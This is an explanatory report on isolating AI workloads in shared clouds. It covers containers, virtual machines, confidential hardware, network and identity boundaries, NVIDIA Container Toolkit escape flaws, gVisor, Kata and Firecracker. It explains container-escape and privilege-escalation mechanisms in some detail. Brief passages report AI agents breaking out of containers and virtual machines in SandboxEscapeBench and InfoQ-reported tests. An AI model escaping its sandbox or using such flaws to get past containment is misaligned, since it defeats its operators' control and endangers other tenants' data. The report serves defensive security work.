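# Isolating AI workloads on shared infrastructure: containers, virtual machines, trusted hardware and managed ML platforms

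## What isolation means on shared AI infrastructure

Isolation means keeping one user's programs and data out of reach of everyone else who uses or runs the same equipment. It matters for AI because many organisations train and run their models on rented servers, networks and graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in machine learning) that a cloud provider also rents to other customers. The provider uses containers, virtual machines, trusted hardware, network rules and access permissions to keep those customers apart.

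Suppose one server in a cloud data centre holds eight GPUs. A medical software company uses four of them to fine-tune a language model (train an existing model further) on letters about patients. A retailer uses the other four to run a customer-service chatbot, with a model that one of its engineers downloaded from a public repository. Each company is a tenant, meaning a customer or user group whose work the provider must keep separate from that of others on the same infrastructure. The host is the physical machine they share, which has its own operating system.

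The medical company has four parties to worry about. The first is another tenant, such as the retailer or, more likely, somebody who has broken into the retailer's chatbot. The second is the operator, which means the cloud provider and any employee with administrator's rights on the host. The third is an outsider with stolen credentials, who may not need access to the server because a copied password or access key can open the company's storage from anywhere. The fourth is the company's own workload, which has to be kept from harming things outside its boundary. A training job often includes code that its owner did not write and has not read, and an AI agent (a model connected to software that carries out its commands) may escape the environment its owner meant it to stay in.

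No single boundary addresses all four. Isolating two containers from each other does not stop someone who logs in with a valid key. Encrypted memory keeps the operator from reading the patients' letters, but it does not protect them from a malicious program already running inside the encrypted part.

### Containers

A container is a group of processes with a restricted view of the system, so from inside it looks like a separate machine. But all containers on a host share one kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, devices and processes. The restrictions come from several kernel features with different functions.

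Namespaces determine what a container can see. Each container gets its own list of processes and its own network interfaces, so the retailer's chatbot cannot list or interfere with the medical company's training processes. Control groups determine how much of the processor, memory and disk a container can use. According to Docker's security notes, control groups play no part in keeping one container from another's data. They are still useful on a shared platform because they stop a misbehaving chatbot from taking resources that the training run next to it needs.

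System-call filters limit the requests that programs in a container can make to the kernel. Each kind of request, such as opening a file or a network connection, is a system call, and Linux filters these calls with seccomp. Docker's default seccomp profile is an allowlist that blocks around 44 of more than 300 calls, a compromise that leaves most applications working. Docker blocks one call because it caused an old container escape, and three others because attackers can use flaws behind them to break out.

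Linux also has an all-powerful account, root. By default, Docker removes most of root's powers inside a container. It can also map the container's root to an ordinary user on the host, so that a process that escapes the container has few rights there, but an administrator has to turn this option on.

The kernel enforces all of these restrictions, so a single kernel flaw can undo them together. A recent example is Copy Fail, which became public on 29 April 2026. In 2017, kernel developers added a shortcut to Linux's cryptographic code that reused the same memory for input and output. According to Microsoft's *CVE-2026-31431 Copy Fail vulnerability enables Linux root privilege escalation* (2026), the shortcut let an ordinary user alter the kernel's in-memory copy of any file the user could read, including programs that run as root. The whole machine shares these copies, so a change made inside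 one container reaches the other containers and the host. The attacker needs neither root in the container nor network access.

The flaw scores 7.8 out of 10 for severity. According to Microsoft's *Security bulletins* (2026), the main condition for exploiting it is that the attacker can already run code on the machine, for example in a container. Almost every tenant on a shared AI server meets that condition, because tenants rent the server to run code.

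Either a patched kernel or a filter that blocks access to the faulty code prevents the attack. Docker's default filter did not block access until version 29.4.3. When Docker (2026) explained this in late May, Ubuntu, one of the most widely used versions of Linux, still had no patched kernel. AWS's *Ongoing updates on Copy.fail and variants* (2026) set out a timetable for SageMaker, Amazon's managed machine-learning platform. Training jobs that started after 15 May, sixteen days after disclosure, would get the patched kernel automatically. Users of its notebooks (interactive programming environments) had to restart them, and customers with HyperPod clusters had to install the update themselves. As of 1 May, Microsoft had seen only limited exploitation, most of it tests of the published demonstration. The case is therefore good evidence of how far an attack could have spread and how long systems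 stayed vulnerable, but weak evidence of actual harm.

Even companies that sell container services warn that containers provide limited isolation. In Kubernetes, the standard software for running containers across a cluster of machines, each machine is called a node and each small group of containers a pod. The project's *Multi-tenancy* guide describes containers as a weaker boundary than virtual machines. Google Cloud's *Multitenancy overview* says that Kubernetes "cannot guarantee perfectly secure isolation between tenants". For tenants who may be hostile to one another, Microsoft's *Secure container access* says to "only trust a hypervisor". Google and Microsoft both earn money from Kubernetes, so their warnings are easier to believe than a competitor's would be.

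Giving each tenant its own nodes limits what an attacker can reach by escaping from a container, because the machine runs only that tenant's containers. But every node also runs an agent that receives instructions from the cluster's control plane, the services that create, configure and schedule workloads. The Kubernetes project warns that a skilled attacker can use that agent's permissions to move to other nodes. For this reason, Microsoft treats the entire cluster, rather than the individual node, as the unit of security.

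### Virtual machines and trusted hardware

A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer with its own kernel. A software layer called the hypervisor runs the VMs on a host and controls their access to its processor, memory and devices. If the medical company and the retailer each have their own VM, somebody who exploits Copy Fail in the chatbot takes over the retailer's kernel, but the exploit doesn't by itself give them control of the medical company's.

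The processor keeps each VM's memory separate by translating every address twice. When a program in a VM reads from memory, the processor first uses tables belonging to the VM's own kernel to convert the program's address into a location in what looks like physical memory from inside the VM. It then converts that location into a place in the real memory chips, using tables that only the hypervisor can edit. In this second set of tables, the hypervisor maps each tenant only to its own share of memory. Even an attacker with full control of the retailer's kernel therefore can't produce an address that leads to the patients' letters.

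Hypervisors have bugs too, although they usually offer the VM a much narrower interface than several hundred system calls. Two VMs on one processor also still share some of its parts, such as caches, and one VM can use the timing of those parts to infer what the other is doing. This kind of indirect signal is called a side channel.

Devices need a separate boundary because the tables above restrict only the processor. A GPU or network card can read and write the host's memory directly, and the Linux kernel documentation's *VFIO* page calls this access the greatest risk to a system's integrity. A tenant who could program a GPU freely could make it copy another tenant's memory. An IOMMU, a hardware unit between devices and memory, prevents this by translating the addresses that devices use, so that each device can reach only the memory the host has assigned to it. With an IOMMU, a provider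 can offer GPU passthrough, which gives one VM direct and exclusive use of a physical GPU.

The IOMMU cannot isolate devices from each other when the traffic between them bypasses it. For example, two devices behind the same bridge can exchange data directly if the bridge forwards requests itself. Linux therefore puts devices it cannot separate into one group and allows the group only one owner. Whether two tenants can safely each have a GPU in the same server thus depends partly on how the manufacturer wired the server.

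This stronger boundary can slow training. In *MaLV-OS*, Bitchebe and Balmau (2025) ran three training workloads on a physical server and again in a VM with GPU passthrough, with the same amount of memory and number of CPU cores. Training took 13% longer on average in the VM. The largest slowdown was 37%, for a program that segments medical images on eight GPUs. Bitchebe and Balmau attribute it to the CPU, which has to prepare the images before the GPUs can start. The GPUs were V100s, which are several generations old, so the exact figures may not apply to newer hardware.

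Customers often run containers inside their VMs as well, because the hypervisor separates them from other customers while the containers organise work within one company. For code that a provider must assume to be malicious, the Kubernetes documentation suggests giving each pod its own small VM or a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program.

None of this restrains the operator, who controls the hypervisor. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that keeps code and data encrypted and protected even from the machine's operator. A virtual machine whose entire memory is protected this way is called a confidential VM. Before sending any data, the customer can ask for attestation, a signed statement from the hardware that identifies the hardware and software running.

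### Networks

Network isolation controls which other machines a program can connect to and which can connect to it, whereas the boundaries described so far control what it can access on its own machine. A virtual network is a private range of addresses that the provider's software creates on switches and cables that all customers share. Machines in the medical company's virtual network can reach one another, but the retailer's machines have no route to them unless someone sets one up.

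Cloud services such as file storage normally sit outside the customer's virtual network, at public addresses. A private endpoint gives the service an address inside that network, and the customer can then switch off the public one. This is the main network defence against stolen credentials, because a thief outside the network cannot reach the service even with valid credentials.

Outbound rules restrict which destinations a workload may contact, so they protect against the workload itself. If the training code contains a hidden routine that uploads the patients' letters, a rule that permits only the company's own storage will stop the upload. A rule that permits a large public storage service may not, because it usually also allows access to the attacker's account on that service.

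These protections exist only where somebody has set them up. By default, every pod in a Kubernetes cluster can exchange unencrypted traffic with every other pod. Administrators can write network policies to restrict traffic between pods, but the policies have no effect unless the cluster has a network plug-in that supports them.

Training AI models across many machines needs very fast connections. These often use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which network cards move data straight between the memories of two machines and bypass both kernels. Kubernetes network policies govern ordinary internet traffic and have no effect on RDMA traffic. *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services* (Watson, Kawafi and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as a result, containers on the same node of Isambard-AI, a British national supercomputer for AI research, shared the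 fast network card with no separation between tenants.

The team's fix, adopted from earlier work by Friese and colleagues, adds a second layer of isolation for the fast network. Each container gets the right to use a numbered domain, the network card marks outgoing packets with that number, and the switches deliver them only within the same domain. A container cannot claim another tenant's number because the right is tied to its network namespace, whose identity the host assigns and code inside the container cannot change.

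The same machine was also used to test an environment for sensitive medical data with fairly strict network isolation. The computing cluster has no direct public connection. Requests reach it only through a proxy in a separate access cluster, which also stores the approved container images.

### Identity

A program in the cloud needs permission to use other services. The medical company's training job, for example, has to read the letters from storage and save the finished model. Its engineers could paste an access key into the code, but keys in code tend to end up in shared repositories. Cloud providers therefore offer managed identities, which are cloud accounts attached to a machine or service. Any code running there can use the account's permissions.

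The code gets those permissions from the metadata service, which is available to each cloud machine at a fixed internal address. A program requests a token, a temporary credential, from this service and presents it to the storage service. The program doesn't supply a password, because the provider accepts the request's origin on this machine as sufficient proof.

This convenience creates a risk, because the metadata service gives the token to any code running on the machine, including a malicious library bundled with the company's own program. In a cluster, a container can often reach its node's metadata service too, unless the administrator has blocked access, and obtain an identity meant for the whole machine. The permissions attached to the identity determine what an attacker can reach. Someone who takes over the retailer's chatbot can read only the product catalogue if the chatbot's permissions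 stop there, but can get into all of the company's storage if a hurried administrator gave the chatbot that much access. This can happen even when the container and the VM isolate the workload correctly.

An attacker may not need to run code on the machine. Server-side request forgery (SSRF) is a flaw that lets a user make a service send requests to addresses the user cannot reach directly. Suppose the chatbot can open web links that customers paste into the conversation. If it does not check where a link leads, a customer can point it at the metadata service, and the reply may contain a token. Cloud providers have made this harder. Azure requires a special header on requests to the metadata service, and the newer version of Amazon's service requires the caller to open a session first. A simple link-fetching program would not meet these requirements, but code running on the machine easily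 can.

Identity is also where the boundaries depend on each other most. A stolen token works from anywhere unless a network rule blocks it, and a network rule that lets the training job reach its storage doesn't limit what the job can read or delete there.

| Boundary | What tenants still share beneath it | Whom it keeps out | Whom it does not keep out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel and its device drivers | Other tenants, and the workload itself, as long as the kernel has no usable flaw | The operator; anyone with valid credentials; a tenant with a kernel exploit |
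| Virtual machine | The hypervisor and the physical processor | Other tenants, even with full control of their own kernel; the workload itself, as far as the host is concerned | The operator; anyone with valid credentials |
| TEE (confidential VM) | The physical hardware and trust in its manufacturer | The operator and other tenants who try to read memory | Anyone with valid credentials; malicious code inside the protected area |
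| Network isolation | Physical switches, network cards and the provider's control plane | Outsiders, even with a stolen key; the workload, if it tries to contact a forbidden destination | The operator; a workload that sends data through a permitted destination |
| Identity and permissions | The provider's login and permission service | Anyone without a valid token; a workload that asks for more than its permissions allow | The operator; whoever holds the token, including every program on the machine |

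### Why AI work strains these boundaries

Giving each tenant a dedicated machine avoids problems with neighbours, and for an ordinary web server this is often affordable. With GPUs it quickly gets expensive. Bitchebe and Balmau quote Amazon prices of $32.77 to $40.96 an hour for a machine with eight A100 GPUs. Running one around the clock at the lower price costs about $287,000 a year. Passthrough, the cleanest way to give a VM a GPU, reserves the whole card for one tenant, and much of the card then sits idle. GPU usage in Bitchebe and Balmau's experiments ranged from 18% to 62%. Those measurements come from old cards and from training jobs that spend a lot of time waiting for data. *GPU-Virt-Bench* (2025) gives a higher range of 60 to 80% for inference, the work of answering requests with a trained model. Neither range should count as typical, but both leave paid-for capacity unused.

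So providers have a strong reason to put several tenants on one GPU, either by letting them take turns or by dividing the GPU into partitions. *An Online Fragmentation-Aware GPU Scheduler for Multi-Tenant MIG-based Clouds* (2025) notes that the more workloads fit on a provider's GPUs, the more rent it can collect. The same paper points out that a provider usually knows little about how those workloads behave or how long they will run. This makes it hard for the provider to judge which tenants are safe to combine.

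Tenants can also share the program that serves a model, which sits above all of these boundaries. Such programs keep the intermediate results for text they have already processed in a key-value cache, and can save work by reusing them when another request begins with the same words. *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems for running language models, lists leaks of prompts between tenants among the dangers of sharing these caches. A hypervisor does not prevent such leaks. If the retailer and the medical company both sent their requests to one serving program, none of the boundaries described so far would separate them.

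AI developers also run a lot of other people's code, sometimes without thinking of it as code. A container image is a packaged file system with programs in it, and starting a container from a stranger's image means running the stranger's programs. Even unpacking an image carries some risk. The background service that manages Docker's containers normally runs as root, and Docker counts image loading among the inputs that an attacker might use against it. Model files can also contain code, though they look like large tables of numbers. A long-popular format for models in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, is based on a Python mechanism that can execute instructions while it loads a file. The model that the retailer's engineer downloaded could have contained such instructions.

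Finally, GPU drivers weaken container isolation where it is already weakest, at the shared kernel. A driver is the software an operating system uses to control a device. GPU drivers are large, and part of each runs inside the kernel with full kernel privileges. A container that uses a GPU needs access to the driver and the manufacturer's libraries, and a program with root privileges has to set up that access each time such a container starts. With passthrough, the driver runs in the tenant's own VM, where a flaw in it harms that tenant first. On a host that runs containers directly, a flaw in the driver is a flaw in the kernel that all tenants share, and a mistake in the program that sets up access can give whoever wrote the container image control of the whole machine.

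## GPU containers: the NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaws of 2024 and 2025

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit is the program that usually gives containers access to NVIDIA GPUs. Between September 2024 and July 2025, NVIDIA disclosed three serious flaws in it that let the author of a container image reach the host. An attacker could exploit all three without a kernel bug, while the host was still preparing the container and before the customer's program had started.

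### How a GPU reaches a container

An ordinary container image contains everything its program needs except the kernel. A program that uses a GPU also loads libraries from the GPU driver, and their version has to match the part of the driver in the host's kernel. Someone building an image on a laptop can't know which version a cloud server will have, so the server has to add its own copies of the libraries each time a container starts. It also has to add the device files through which Linux programs access hardware.

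Suppose the retailer from the earlier example starts its chatbot from an image. The image contains files and settings, including environment variables (named values that a program receives when it starts). Docker combines these settings with the retailer's start command into a specification, a text file that lists the program to run, the folders it may see and the restrictions on it. Docker then normally passes the specification to runc, a small program that creates the namespaces and starts the container.

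According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, when a container needs a GPU, NVIDIA's runtime receives the specification first, adds a hook to it and passes it to runc. A hook is a program that runc runs at a fixed point in a container's life. NVIDIA's original hook runs after runc has created the container but before the chatbot starts. It reads the specification to find out which GPUs the container should get, then calls a command-line tool that adds the device files and driver libraries to the container.

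The hook runs as root on the host because an ordinary user may not place the host's files and devices inside a container. So whenever a container starts, a root process briefly works on a file system that a customer filled and follows a specification that the customer partly wrote.

With a newer method, the Container Device Interface (CDI), the administrator generates a file in advance that lists the devices, libraries and hooks for each GPU, which leaves less to work out when a container starts. Some of the flaws below affected only one of the two methods, so whether a server was vulnerable depended on its configuration as well as its toolkit version.

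### CVE-2025-23266

On 17 May 2025, Nir Ohfeld and Shir Tamari of the cloud-security company Wiz exploited a flaw in the toolkit at Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest that pays for previously unknown flaws in current products. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (Childs, 2025) gives the prize as $30,000 and classifies the bug as "External Initialization of Trusted Variables", meaning that an outsider can set values that a program treats as its own. The flaw was later listed as CVE-2025-23266 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

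The flaw was in a hook called enable-cuda-compat, which helps containers built for a newer version of CUDA run on a host with an older driver. CUDA is NVIDIA's programming platform for GPUs. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that this hook is a different type from the original one. The original type starts with a clean set of environment variables, while this type inherits the container image's variables unless configured not to, and nobody had configured it that way.

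That matters because some environment variables change how Linux starts a program, including which code it loads before the program's own. A customer could therefore put a setting in an image, apparently for the customer's own program, that would also apply to a root process on the host. The hook's working directory was the container's file system, so the code to load could come from the same image. The host then ran the customer's code as root, which let the customer read or change the data of every other container on the server. In the running example, an image that the retailer downloaded from a stranger could have given that stranger access to the patients' letters.

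Wiz's demonstration needed only three lines of build instructions for the image, plus the code to load, and didn't involve memory corruption or guesswork. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025), from the organisation that runs the contest, attributes the flaw to a lack of restrictions on environment variables before the hook starts. Images have good reason to set variables for their own programs, and the hook needs root rights, but the design should not have let those variables reach the hook. Security engineers call this kind of program a confused deputy, because it uses its high privileges on behalf of somebody who has none.

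NVIDIA published its bulletin on 15 July 2025, 59 days after the contest, and rated the flaw's severity 9.0 out of 10. CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN454* (2025), a notice from the security team of the French research network, reproduces the bulletin in full. The flaw affects toolkit versions up to and including 1.17.7, but versions before 1.17.5 are affected only in CDI mode. Version 1.17.8 fixes it. Administrators who could not upgrade immediately could disable the hook, which also disabled the compatibility feature.

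Sources disagree about which versions of the GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit across a Kubernetes cluster, are vulnerable. Wiz lists versions up to and including 25.3.1. NVIDIA's bulletin lists versions up to and including 25.3.0 and gives 25.3.1 as the fixed version, as does GCVE's *CVE-2025-23266*, a public vulnerability record. Wiz's figure is probably a mistake, since its own advice on installing the fixed toolkit by hand is for users of versions before 25.3.1. Sources also differ on how long NVIDIA took. Wiz counts the contest as the report to NVIDIA, while Zero Day Initiative dates the report to 5 June, which would mean NVIDIA took 40 days.

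The number of exposed systems is much less certain. According to The Hacker News, Wiz said that the flaw affected 37% of cloud environments. This is Wiz's own estimate, and the company sells a product that scans cloud environments for such flaws. The figure also doesn't show how many of those environments let strangers supply images or put several customers on one host. Without either condition, the flaw is hard to use and exposes less. The American cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation by 18 July, but that was only three days after the bulletin.

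### Earlier and later flaws

The fix is less reassuring because Wiz had found another container escape in the same toolkit a year earlier, CVE-2024-0132. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-0132*, a specially crafted image could gain access to the host's file system in the toolkit's default configuration, though not where CDI was in use. This flaw also scored 9.0. Wiz withheld the technical details for months to give NVIDIA and the cloud providers time to repair their systems.

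The cause was a race between a check and the action that follows it. A program checks that a path is safe, for example that it leads to a folder of libraries inside the container, and then uses the path. If an attacker can change where the path leads between those two steps, the program acts on a location it never checked. Such changes are easy on Linux because a symbolic link, a small file that points to another location, can take the place of almost any file or folder. If the program runs as root, that other location can be anywhere on the host.

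In October 2024, the security company Trend Micro examined NVIDIA's first patch and found that a specially made container could still reach the host's files. This flaw became CVE-2025-23359, with a severity score of 8.3. Versions up to 1.17.3 were vulnerable by default. Version 1.17.4, the second patch, is vulnerable only if an administrator turns on an option to take CUDA compatibility libraries from the container. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23359* notes that working demonstration code existed by April 2025.

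The July 2025 flaw may be a side effect of that repair. The enable-cuda-compat hook handles the same sort of compatibility libraries as the old feature. According to NVIDIA's bulletin, the hook created a vulnerability outside CDI mode starting in version 1.17.5, the release after the one that disabled the old feature. This timing suggests that the hook replaced the feature, but doesn't prove it.

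NVIDIA has also fixed similar but less prominent flaws. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 1.17.0 mention links that could escape the container's file system while the container was starting (CVE-2024-0134). A Red Hat bug report by Hanwate (2025) concerns improper isolation in the toolkit (CVE-2024-0135). The July 2025 bulletin also covers a second flaw, CVE-2025-23267, which researchers at Huawei Cloud found in another hook. The toolkit again followed a link that came with the image, and an attacker could use this to damage data or stop the service, but not to take control.

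*Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports that an IBM researcher won $50,000 at that year's contest by exploiting the toolkit with a single bug. A second team ran out of time. On 1 July 2026, NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2026-24260, another race between check and use, which can let an attacker run code with higher privileges. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) lists the toolkit up to 1.19.0 and the GPU Operator up to 26.3.1 as vulnerable, and rates the attack as harder to carry out than the one from 2025. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* gives 1.19.1 as the fixed version of the toolkit. Childs doesn't describe the contest bug, so it may or may not be CVE-2026-24260.

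| Flaw | Disclosed | Type of error | Severity | Last vulnerable toolkit version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | September 2024 | Race between checking a path and using it | 9.0 | 1.16.1 |
| CVE-2025-23359 | February 2025 | The same race, after an incomplete repair | 8.3 | 1.17.3 (default settings) |
| CVE-2025-23266 | July 2025 | Root process inherits the image's environment variables | 9.0 | 1.17.7 |
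| CVE-2025-23267 | July 2025 | Root process follows a link in the image | 8.5 | 1.17.7 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | July 2026 | Race between check and use | 8.5 | 1.19.0 |

Other container software has had similar flaws. In January 2024 the developers of runc fixed CVE-2024-21626. runc had left a file descriptor for the host's file system open while setting up a container, and an image could exploit it through its choice of working directory. In November 2025 the developers disclosed three more flaws (CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565 and CVE-2025-52881), in which runc mounted or wrote to files during set-up without properly checking whether an attacker had replaced them with links. The effects ranged from crashing the host to escaping onto it.

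These look like a recurring class of flaw. The programs and details differ, but each time a privileged program prepares a container by handling files or settings that an untrusted person chose. Better checks help with individual bugs, but this arrangement remains because a program with root rights has to put the driver into the container.

### Whether containers are enough

Fixing these bugs doesn't make containers a safe way to separate tenants who don't trust each other, because one usable flaw in the kernel, runc or the toolkit gives an attacker the host and every other tenant's models and data. Tenants of a shared AI service choose their own images, and an attacker needed only a malicious image to exploit several of these flaws. NVIDIA disclosed at least seven flaws in its toolkit alone between September 2024 and July 2026, so a provider should expect another. Wiz advises designers to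 "assume a vulnerability" and add at least one strong barrier, such as virtualisation. It had already used similar escapes to reach customers' data at services that host models, including Replicate.

Flaws in the shared kernel also put containers at risk. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* reports on a kernel flaw that an AI system from the security company XBOW found in rarely reviewed code. It lets a user with network-administration rights become root, and many privileged containers have those rights. The article also cites another company, Depthfirst, which counted 5,976 kernel vulnerabilities published since the start of 2026. That count overstates the danger, because the kernel's developers give a catalogue number to almost any bug fix that might conceivably affect security. Both companies also sell AI tools that look for vulnerabilities.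 It is more worrying that the major Linux distributions are slow to deliver the fixes, much as they were with Copy Fail.

Defenders of containers can answer that most organisations don't rent servers to strangers. A hospital's research department or a bank's modelling team knows its users and can decide which images they run. If it patches quickly and removes features it doesn't need, it may never be exposed to a particular flaw. For example, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2025-23267*, the company's AI product was not vulnerable to the flaws of July 2025 because it used CDI mode with a recent toolkit and did not use the enable-cuda-compat hook. If a hospital or bank team like this put every job in its own VM, it would use money and GPU time to protect users from their colleagues.

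This is a reasonable answer, but it depends more on control over images than on patching. Even a fully patched server was vulnerable to CVE-2025-23266 from the time the faulty hook was introduced until the bulletin, including the weeks after the contest. During that time, an organisation that built its own images would have been fairly safe, but one whose engineers downloaded images from public repositories would not, even if it had no outside customers. Wiz therefore advises administrators to start by patching servers that run untrusted or public images, whether or not those servers face the internet. It lists tricking developers and tampering with image repositories as likely ways for attackers to get in.

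AI agents weaken the answer further, because an agent may write and run code that no colleague has looked at. In March 2026, SandboxEscapeBench, a test of whether language models can break out of containers, found that the models could identify and exploit weaknesses the testers had planted.

### gVisor and Kata Containers

Two open-source projects keep the convenience of containers but prevent the customer's program from using the host's kernel directly. Both accept ordinary container images and can replace runc, so an administrator can isolate some workloads more strongly and leave the rest unchanged.

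gVisor, which Google released in 2018, puts a substitute kernel between the program and the host. When the program makes a system call, gVisor intercepts it and answers it in a separate program, written in a language that rules out many memory errors. That program still needs the host's kernel for some things, but it uses a much smaller set of calls. Copy Fail depends on a fault in Linux's own cryptographic code, which a program inside gVisor can't call directly. The price is speed. Work with many system calls, such as reading thousands of small files, slows down noticeably, while long calculations slow down little.

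GPUs fit this design less well because gVisor has no NVIDIA driver of its own. Instead, a component called nvproxy checks the program's requests to the driver against a list of known types and forwards the permitted ones to the real driver in the host's kernel. This is enough for CUDA programs, including the training and running of language models, and Google offers gVisor with GPUs in its Kubernetes service. But nvproxy works only with certain NVIDIA cards and driver versions, since NVIDIA changes the format of the requests between driver releases. A permitted request can also still trigger a flaw in the driver, so the gVisor project tells users to keep the driver up to date. gVisor doesn't necessarily protect against the toolkit flaws either, because if the host still uses NVIDIA's toolkit to prepare the container, that step happens outside gVisor.

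Kata Containers puts each pod in a small VM with its own Linux kernel. An agent inside the VM creates the containers there, while Kubernetes goes on treating the pod like any other. An attacker who breaks out of the container still has to get past the hypervisor. (How such small VMs work is a subject of its own, and the design of the hypervisor matters a good deal.)

Kata normally uses GPU passthrough, but it can also use NVIDIA's licensed virtual GPUs, which share one card among several VMs. The driver runs inside the VM, as does the toolkit's hook in the set-up the Kata project describes for NVIDIA cards. In that set-up, a malicious image exploiting CVE-2025-23266 would still make the hook run its code as root, but only inside a VM that contains nothing except the attacker's own pod. If the retailer and the medical company each ran their containers this way, the retailer would still lose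 its chatbot, but the attacker could not reach the patients' letters.

Passthrough still requires a whole card for each VM, and starting a VM with a GPU takes longer than starting a container. The host also has to reserve all of the VM's memory in advance, because the card may write to any part of it. These drawbacks matter little for a training run of several days, but more for a service that starts GPU containers on demand and stops them after a minute.

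A VM can also lose much of its advantage if it shares folders with the host. Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs AI agents in small VMs, shares a workspace folder with the user's computer so that the agent can edit files there. Security NEXT's *隔離実行環境「Docker Sandboxes」に複数脆弱性* (2026) reports two flaws that Docker fixed in September 2026, the worse rated 9.4. A malicious program in the VM could place symbolic links in the workspace and use them to reach other files on the host. Docker advised anyone who could not update to let the agent work on a copy of the files and to give the VM no writable folder on the host.

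## Virtual machines: Firecracker and leaks between cloud guests

The boundary around a virtual machine can fail in two ways. A bug in the hypervisor may let a program inside the VM take over the host. Even if the hypervisor works correctly, the processor it shares with every tenant's programs may leak traces of one program's data to another. Firecracker, which Amazon released as open-source software in 2018, is designed to reduce the danger from bugs by removing most of the hypervisor's code. Removing code does much less to reduce processor leaks, which were measured in two experiments made public in 2025, VMScape and L1TF Reloaded.

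### Why an ordinary virtual machine needs so much code

On Linux, the hypervisor usually has two parts. One is KVM, a component of the host's kernel that uses the processor's virtualisation features to run the VM and keep its memory separate. The other is the virtual machine monitor, an ordinary program on the host that simulates the VM's hardware, such as disks and network cards. The best-known monitor is QEMU. When software in the VM sends a command to a simulated device, the processor pauses the VM and QEMU simulates the device's response.

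Every simulated device is host software that processes commands from a tenant. The survey *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026) lists real VM escapes through memory errors in QEMU's emulated versions of a Cirrus graphics card and the NE2000, a network card from the 1980s. Hardly any cloud customers need either device, but QEMU includes them because its developers want it to run almost any operating system.

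### What Firecracker leaves out

Amazon built Firecracker for Lambda, a service that runs customers' short programs (functions) on demand. Lambda originally put each function in a container and each customer in a separate VM, so Amazon had to fit work of changing size into fixed-size VMs. Amazon wanted to give each function its own VM. Some functions needed only 128 MB of memory, so a server with a terabyte of memory could hold about 8,000 of them.

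*Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes how a team at Amazon kept KVM and replaced QEMU with a new monitor. The monitor simulates a network card, a disk, a serial port and part of a keyboard controller. It can't boot Windows without major changes or move a running VM to another host. The team wrote it in Rust, a programming language that rules out many memory errors of the kind found in QEMU's devices. Amazon calls the resulting small virtual machines microVMs.

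Firecracker also doesn't let a VM share folders with the host. File systems are large and complicated, and sharing one would expose much of the host's kernel. Instead, each VM gets a simulated disk and manages the files on it with its own kernel. The Docker Sandboxes flaws of September 2026, which let a VM use links in a shared folder to reach the host's files, suggest this was a sensible choice.

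The designers also planned for bugs in Firecracker itself. Before a VM starts, a wrapper called the jailer confines the Firecracker process with the same kernel features that containers use, and gives it a file system that holds only what that VM needs. An attacker who exploits a bug in the simulated disk would therefore control a process that can do very little, and would need a second flaw to reach the rest of the host.

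| | QEMU | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the program | More than 1.4 million lines | About 50,000 lines |
| Simulated devices | More than 40 | Network card, disk, serial port, part of a keyboard controller |
| System calls | Needs up to 270 | May use 24, plus 30 device-control requests |
| Extra memory per VM | About 131 MB | About 3 MB |
| Incoming network traffic, one connection | 23.8 Gb/s | 15.6 Gb/s |

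These figures leave out KVM, which adds about 120,000 lines to the host's kernel. Firecracker also relies on Linux to schedule VMs and manage their memory. A bug in KVM can therefore endanger both Firecracker and QEMU hosts.

### Start-up time, memory and AI-written code

Agache and colleagues tested Firecracker version 0.20 in early 2020 on a server with 48 processor cores. They report that a microVM starts running application code in less than 125 milliseconds and that one host can create up to 150 microVMs a second. When they started 50 microVMs at a time, with the settings already loaded, 99% booted within 146 milliseconds.

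Those times depend on a Linux kernel with almost all its drivers removed. Ubuntu's standard kernel took 900 milliseconds longer in the same set-up. The measurements also ended when the kernel launched its first program, so they exclude any time a job then spends loading a large machine-learning library.

The memory saving matters more for a service like Lambda. With 8,000 small functions on a server, QEMU's overhead alone would fill the server's whole terabyte of memory, while Firecracker's would take about 24 GB. But Firecracker's access to disks and networks was slower. A microVM completed about 13,000 small disk reads a second on hardware capable of more than 340,000. Agache and colleagues expected to improve these speeds, and the software has changed a good deal since. They were also testing their own product, though they published their scripts and data.

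Fast starts and low overhead suit AI agents too. An agent that writes a script to analyse a spreadsheet may need a computer for only a few seconds. E2B, a company that rents out environments for AI-written code, runs them in Firecracker microVMs. Amazon's AgentCore service gives each user's session with an agent its own microVM.

In the 2020 design, Lambda ran only one function in each microVM but reused the microVM for later calls to that function for up to 12 hours. If a company used a single function to run AI-written scripts for all its customers, one customer's script could therefore leave files or altered programs behind for the next. Although Firecracker would separate the company from other companies, the company would have to separate its own customers from each other.

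InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) reports on tests in which AI agents tried to break out of virtual machines. The tests indicated that traditional VMs are inadequate against agents with strong hacking skills, and that Firecracker contains them only partly.

### The GPU problem

Firecracker's designers started from a monitor that Google wrote for Chrome OS and removed several drivers, including the one for GPUs. They also left out PCI, the standard connection for a server's GPUs. Firecracker gained optional PCI support for its own simulated devices in 2025, but still had no supported way to give a microVM a physical GPU at that point. Providers that want a small VM with a GPU can use Cloud Hypervisor, a monitor that shares much of Firecracker's code and supports passthrough.

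Adding passthrough to Firecracker would undermine much of what makes it cheap. Lambda makes money by promising its functions more memory and processor time than the server has, because most of them are idle at any moment. Agache and colleagues report ratios of up to ten to one in production. A VM with passthrough can't be oversubscribed this way, because it holds a whole card, and all of its memory, even when idle. A server with eight GPUs can run thousands of microVMs but at most eight VMs with a GPU each.

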